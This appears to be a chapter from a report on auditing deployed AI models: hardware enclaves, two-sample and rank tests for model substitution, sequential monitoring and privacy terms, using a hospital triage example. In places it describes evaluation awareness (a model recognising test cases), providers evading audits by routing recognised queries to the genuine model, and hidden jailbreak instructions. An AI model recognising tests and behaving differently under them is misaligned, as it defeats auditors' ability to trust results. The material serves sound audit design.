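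When researchers discover a flaw, users can refuse attestations from the affected software. But earlier audits remain in the public log with signatures that still look valid. An auditor should therefore state that an audit is valid only if the type of chip it ran on is secure.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that readers could rely on whichever maker they trust. But this would put the secrets in more places, and a flaw in any one chip could leak them. The approach would suit an audit of an open model with public questions, where nothing is secret, but would be a poor choice for questions about biological weapons.

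### Questions the auditor thinks of later

Enclaves work best for tests that the auditor can write down in advance. The teams that searched for hidden objectives chose each new test based on what they had found so far. In an enclave, the developer would have to approve the code for each new test, and in the 2024 trial people spent nearly 27 minutes agreeing on a simple one.

Answering flexible questions also leaks more information about the model. An overall score reveals little, but an auditor who could request any activations might use them to reconstruct part of the model. Schnabl and colleagues let only one result leave the enclave. This protects the developer but would give an interpretability researcher almost nothing to study. On-site access under a contract suits interpretability research better, because the researcher can examine many things without taking them away.

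Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make hacking tests safer. If a model tampered with its sandbox, they suggest, the software's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But they explain that the chip measures each layer of software as it loads, so it is unclear how this would catch a change that a model makes an hour later. An enclave with an open internet connection also wouldn't have prevented the attacks of 2026.

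### A genuine run of a poor test

An attestation can prove that a particular model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, but not that MMLU measures anything that matters to a hospital. Like Fraunhofer's certificates, a signed record is only as useful as the test chosen, and the cryptography might lead readers to trust it too much.

Secrecy makes a poor test harder to notice, since outside experts can't criticise questions they haven't seen. Schnabl and colleagues have a regulator approve the test before it runs. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping only the most sensitive tests fully private. Both ideas would help, but the regulator or accrediting body would need staff who can recognise a bad test.

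An enclave also hides the questions from the developer but not from the model, so evaluation awareness remains a problem. The signed record would contain the same hashes whether or not the model had recognised the test.

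## Testing whether a deployed model has changed since its audit

An enclave can prove which model produced an answer, but only if the provider agrees to run the model in one. Most customers of commercial models receive only answers. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of language models sold as online services and found that customers cannot, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. A customer or auditor can still send the service questions and check statistically whether its answers match those of the audited model.

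A mismatch can occur without dishonesty. The provider may have quantised the model to save money, added a *watermark* (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written), or made a mistake in the software that runs it.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a *two-sample test*, a method for judging whether two collections came from the same source. The auditor runs a model's published weights on a trusted machine and collects several reference answers to each prompt in a fixed set, then sends the same prompts to the provider's *endpoint*, the internet address where customers reach the model. If both are running the same model, the endpoint's answers should resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble one another.

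The *maximum mean discrepancy* measures any difference:

D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are two reference answers, z and z′ are two answers from the endpoint, k is the similarity of two answers, and E is the average. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. They then average D over the prompts.

Suppose the hospital's ranking model returns a one-word answer. For a particular patient, the audited version returns "urgent" 90 per cent of the time and "routine" otherwise, while the version now at the endpoint returns "urgent" 70 per cent of the time. Two answers from the audited version agree with probability 0.82, two from the endpoint with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. D is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66, or 0.08. If the two versions returned "urgent" equally often, D would be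 zero.

With only a few answers, D will rarely be zero even if nothing has changed. To see how large D could be by chance, the auditor can pool the answers to each prompt, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate D, repeating this hundreds of times. If the real D is larger than 95 per cent of the values from the random splits, the auditor reports a difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

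Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves, using 25 passages from Wikipedia and an average of ten continuations of each. The test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real change, had a median of 77.4 per cent for quantised and watermarked models. It was much lower when the only change was to store each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. The test also had a better than even chance of detecting that a model had briefly trained on computer code, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. This result is a good reason to retest a whole model after a narrow patch.

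### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whether those weights were run at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. On one measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the answers.

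Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed the audit. He did the work at Stanford University, and the team shared no results with any provider before publication. Anyone can repeat the audit with the code the team released.

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why they differ or whether they are worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Trivial differences can also cause a test to fail. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the test flagged one endpoint in every trial because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged it in 21 per cent of trials.

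If the hospital's model failed the test, a validity condition of the last audit would no longer hold. The auditor would then have to measure the error rate again to find out whether patients are worse off.

### Models whose weights nobody else has

The hospital can't run a closed model on its own machine, but it can save the endpoint's answers about a set of invented patients on the day of the audit and compare later answers with them. This can show that the model has changed since October, but not whether the October version was the one the provider had advertised. The hospital should save plenty of answers, because it can't collect more once the provider withdraws the old version.

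A cheaper method uses the probabilities that some providers return with each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeat a request for a single token and average the log probabilities. This can detect a change to the model as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods, so a hospital could afford to run it every hour.

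But the provider has to supply the probabilities. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found in March 2025 that OpenAI returned up to 20 probabilities per token and Anthropic returned none. The values also varied with the chips and software that ran the model, so a test this sensitive could raise false alarms after harmless maintenance.

### Where tests of the answers fail

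Cai and colleagues tried several other ways to detect a substitute. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling quantised models from the originals. Benchmark scores barely changed, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2 on MMLU at full precision and 77.8 after quantisation. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family, and a provider could change the answer with one line in the system prompt. The simplest check was to choose the most likely token every time and compare the text word for word. It failed because the output of commercial endpoints never exactly matched that of the researchers' own copies, probably owing to differences in hardware and software.

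Even the two-sample test had less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting 8-bit quantisation in smaller models. This is far below the median that Gao and colleagues reported, probably because their figure also covered watermarks and 4-bit quantisation, which are easier to detect.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured error rates for cruder substitutions. They set up endpoints that either ran the claimed model or secretly ran another, such as a small open model in place of GPT-5. The two-sample test missed 18.7 per cent of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent of the honest endpoints. *Fingerprinting*, which sends carefully chosen questions and matches the answers to a list of known models, missed 5 per cent and wrongly flagged 3 per cent. But fingerprints are meant to survive small changes to a model, so they are poorly suited to detecting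 a quantised copy.

Zhang and colleagues then examined *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They found 17 of them used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed the fingerprint check. Two services sold answers as GPT-5's that most closely resembled those of GLM-4 9B, a small open model. This is evidence that the services substituted another model, but it isn't proof.

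The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are more worrying for a hospital. All three services passed the fingerprint check for this model, so an auditor who checked only the model's identity would have approved them. Yet the model's accuracy through them on questions from the American medical licensing exam was about 37 per cent, compared with 84 per cent through Google. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

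### What a clean run of tests proves

The earlier formula for tests without a failure gave the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5 per cent above it. An auditor who needs only an upper limit on the failure rate p can use a slightly lower 95 per cent bound after n clean tests:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Bounding the failure rate at 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 clean tests instead of 368.

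| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound still allows, at a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 per cent | 1 |

The true number of failures may be lower than the bound, or even zero. But at a hospital with 200 emergency patients a day, a model that passed 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail once every five days. A provider with a million requests a day gets little reassurance from a few thousand tests, so it also needs ways to notice failures as they happen.

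### Testing every night without constant false alarms

A hospital that repeats a test every night will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79,

even if nobody has touched the model. Staff who investigate several of these may start to ignore them.

The hospital could lower each test's false-alarm rate to 0.05/30, or about 0.17 per cent. This would keep the chance of any false alarm during the month below 5 per cent, but the test would miss more real changes. The hospital would also have to decide in advance how many nights to test, but continuous verification has no planned end.

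A *sequential test* lets the auditor check the results as often as they like. It can be built from *e-values*. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if there is no effect, which here means the model hasn't changed. An e-value works like the payout on a fair £1 bet that the model has changed. The auditor starts with £1, stakes the whole total each night and multiplies it by that night's e-value.

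For example, the auditor could start with £1 and multiply the total by 4.8 after each night the ordinary test raises an alarm and by 0.8 after each quiet night. If the model hasn't changed, the test raises an alarm on 5 per cent of nights, so the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1 and the bet is fair. The auditor reports a change when the total reaches £20. If more than 5 per cent of unchanged models ever reached £20, an auditor who stopped there would end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible with a fair bet of £1. The chance of wrongly reporting a change therefore stays at or below 5 per cent however long the testing continues.

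In this scheme, a single alarm on the first night raises the total to only £4.80, but a second the next night takes it to £23. A change that the nightly test detects half the time would typically be reported within about five nights. The scheme reacts more slowly after a long quiet period. After ten quiet nights, the total is down to 11 pence, and reaching £20 would take four alarms in a row. The auditor can fix this by starting new bets regularly, but then can't keep the lifetime risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent. Methods that restart in this way instead control the average time between false alarms.

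*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a sequential test that compares a model's behaviour with an earlier version's. The auditor scores each answer for a behaviour of interest and chooses a tolerance so that tiny shifts don't count. This would suit the hospital better than a test that reacts to any difference in wording, because the hospital mainly needs to know whether patients are getting different rankings.

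The guarantee holds only if the bet is still fair given everything that happened on earlier nights. If the hospital compares every new batch with the same 100 saved answers, and those answers happened to be unusual, it could get false alarms night after night. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that sequential detectors applied to real streams of forecasts raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends running the installed software on data known to be clean and counting the alarms. The hospital could do this by repeatedly comparing batches saved from the audited version.

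In the same study, the automatic response to the alarms caused the harm, so the hospital should decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm. It would be sensible to repeat the test on new invented patients first, and to switch to manual ranking only if the repeat test confirms the change or a patient is in danger.

### When the bounds do not hold

The 3/n bound applies only to the kinds of cases that the auditor tested. If infants make up 5 per cent of arrivals and none of the 3,000 invented patients is an infant, the model could misjudge every infant and so fail on 5 per cent of arrivals, 50 times the apparent limit. The tests must also be independent. Ten versions of the same patient with slightly different ages provide much less evidence than ten unrelated patients.

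Evaluation awareness can mislead an auditor even when the two-sample test works perfectly. If both the saved and the current answers come from a model that recognises the invented patients as a test, the two sets will match, but neither will show how the model ranks real patients.

The provider may also recognise the auditor's queries, as a developer could recognise familiar images in SFAIR, and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues describe this attack for known benchmarks but didn't test it. It would be easy against an auditor who sends the same 25 passages ten times each. The auditor would see no failures however many tests they ran, so the bound would be worthless.

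### Experiments with providers that cheat

A provider can also cheat without recognising the auditor, by sending a random share of all requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues simulated this with Llama models. When a quantised copy gave 20 per cent of the answers, the two-sample test detected the substitution about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider.

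The attack works so well because D is proportional to q², where q is the share of answers that come from the substitute. If q is 20 per cent, D is only 4 per cent of its value for a complete substitution, and the auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to compensate. At the prices that Gao and colleagues paid, this would cost less than $25, but sending the same prompts 25 times as often would make the auditor easier to recognise.

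Zhu and colleagues designed a test for this situation. The auditor sends each prompt only once, and the prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so they look like ordinary use. For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model. The auditor uses the trusted copy to score how predictable the words in every answer are, then ranks the endpoint's answer against the 100. If the models are the same, the ranks will be spread evenly. If far more than a tenth of the endpoint's answers fall in the least predictable tenth, the auditor has evidence of a substitute.

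The table shows each test's average power as the share of requests sent to the substitute rises from zero to 100 per cent. Both tests used 100 queries to the endpoint.

| Substitute | Rank test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
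| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral or Gemma with hidden jailbreak instructions | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

The tests are therefore good at detecting when a provider has secretly told a model to ignore its safeguards, but nearly useless for detecting 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. Such copies may do little harm, but a customer who paid for the original would still want to know. The rank test also needs a trusted copy of the model, so the hospital couldn't use it on a closed model. Zhu and colleagues have not tried the rank test against a provider that knows how it works and reroutes the prompts most likely to expose a change.

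These experiments simulated the cheating, so they show what a dishonest provider could do undetected but not how many providers try. The shadow APIs are the best evidence that some sellers misdescribe their models.

A stronger defence is to choose which answers to check only after the provider has given them. *VeriLLM* (2025) does this in a network where many computers share the work of running a model. Each computer commits to its results before a random draw selects some for checking, and test requests look the same as real ones.

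The auditor then needs a way to check an ordinary answer, which is normally difficult because a language model's output is partly random. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the auditor use the same random *seed*, the number that determines the random choices. An auditor with the same weights can then predict nearly every word, and small numerical differences between machines account for the rest. The method distinguished 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. It adds no overhead for the provider, but the provider must agree to share the seed, and someone the provider trusts must hold a copy of the weights. A regulator that keeps a copy of each approved model, as in SFAIR, could do this for a closed model.

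### What real use reveals

Customers may notice a fault before the provider's own tests detect it. In early August 2025, users began complaining about the quality of Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes it to three bugs that intermittently made answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers and that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records on 12 September that the company had put fixes in place for all three.

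The model's name and advertised version had not changed. Because the faults were intermittent, they would have affected a nightly test in much the same way as random substitution, and a small test could easily have missed them. Thousands of users sending many kinds of requests were more likely to encounter them.

Complaints are still poor evidence by themselves. People complain about sound models too, and patients rarely know when the ranking model has placed them too low. A complaint is most useful when it leads someone to the log entry with the input, the answer and the model version.

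Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that auditors should continuously estimate the risk that a deployed system is breaking a stated limit, and step in when that risk becomes too high. The position paper contains no new experiment, but it includes a useful list of six categories to monitor, drawn from a NIST report. The table applies them to the hospital.

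| Category | What the hospital could watch | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Heart attacks ranked outside the top tenth of the queue | Rankings linked to final diagnoses |
| Operation | Late or missing rankings | System logs, changes to the intake form |
| Work with people | How often doctors overrule a ranking | The model's order and the order in which doctors saw patients |
| Safety and security | Instructions typed in the complaint field | Blocked and unblocked text |
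| Compliance | Use of a version that nobody authorised | Version numbers and authorisations |
| Large-scale impact | Longer waits for one group across many hospitals | Totals from each hospital by age, sex and language |

Monitoring is also the only way to detect data drift, such as the share of infants doubling after young families move into a new housing estate. The nightly test on invented patients helps to distinguish data drift from a change in the model. If the results for invented patients stay the same but the model misses more real heart attacks, the patients, the staff or the intake form have probably changed. If both get worse, the model is the first thing to check.

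It often takes time to learn whether a model's answer was correct. A doctor may not confirm a heart attack until the next day, and a patient sent home in error may go to another hospital. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) addresses this by combining a few confirmed results with predictions for the remaining cases. In a test with an artificial drop in a model's quality, this method found the point of change, while a method that used only the confirmed results detected no change. The hospital could have a specialist review a random sample of cases each week and use software to estimate the results for the rest.

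Someone must also decide in advance what counts as a violation. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, so more monitoring wouldn't have settled the dispute.

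### Access and privacy terms

Monitoring requires more sensitive data than a test with invented patients. The sample authorisation let the auditor read past rankings without names for 20 working days, but calculating the rate of missed heart attacks requires linking each ranking to a later diagnosis. The hospital could replace names with codes, keep the key, and do the linking before the auditor sees anything. Codes don't fully protect patients, because someone could still identify, for example, the only infant who arrived on a particular night with a rare condition. The complaint field may also contain names and addresses.

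A reasonable contract would give the auditor weekly totals throughout the year, leaving out any group with fewer than, say, ten patients. After an alarm, the auditor could read individual records for a fixed period, and every record they read would be logged. The contract should bar the auditor and the developer from using these records to train models. It should also require the hospital to keep its logs until the next yearly audit, which is longer than the EU's six-month minimum.

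Privacy also limits how well an auditor can hide a test. Copies of real patients' records would make the most convincing test queries, but sending them to the provider would expose those patients a second time. An auditor can more safely invent patients whose ages, complaints and vital signs follow the same patterns as real ones, and send their records at ordinary times through the hospital's usual account. The provider's contract must permit this, since the auditor would otherwise be disguising tests as real patients without the provider's consent.
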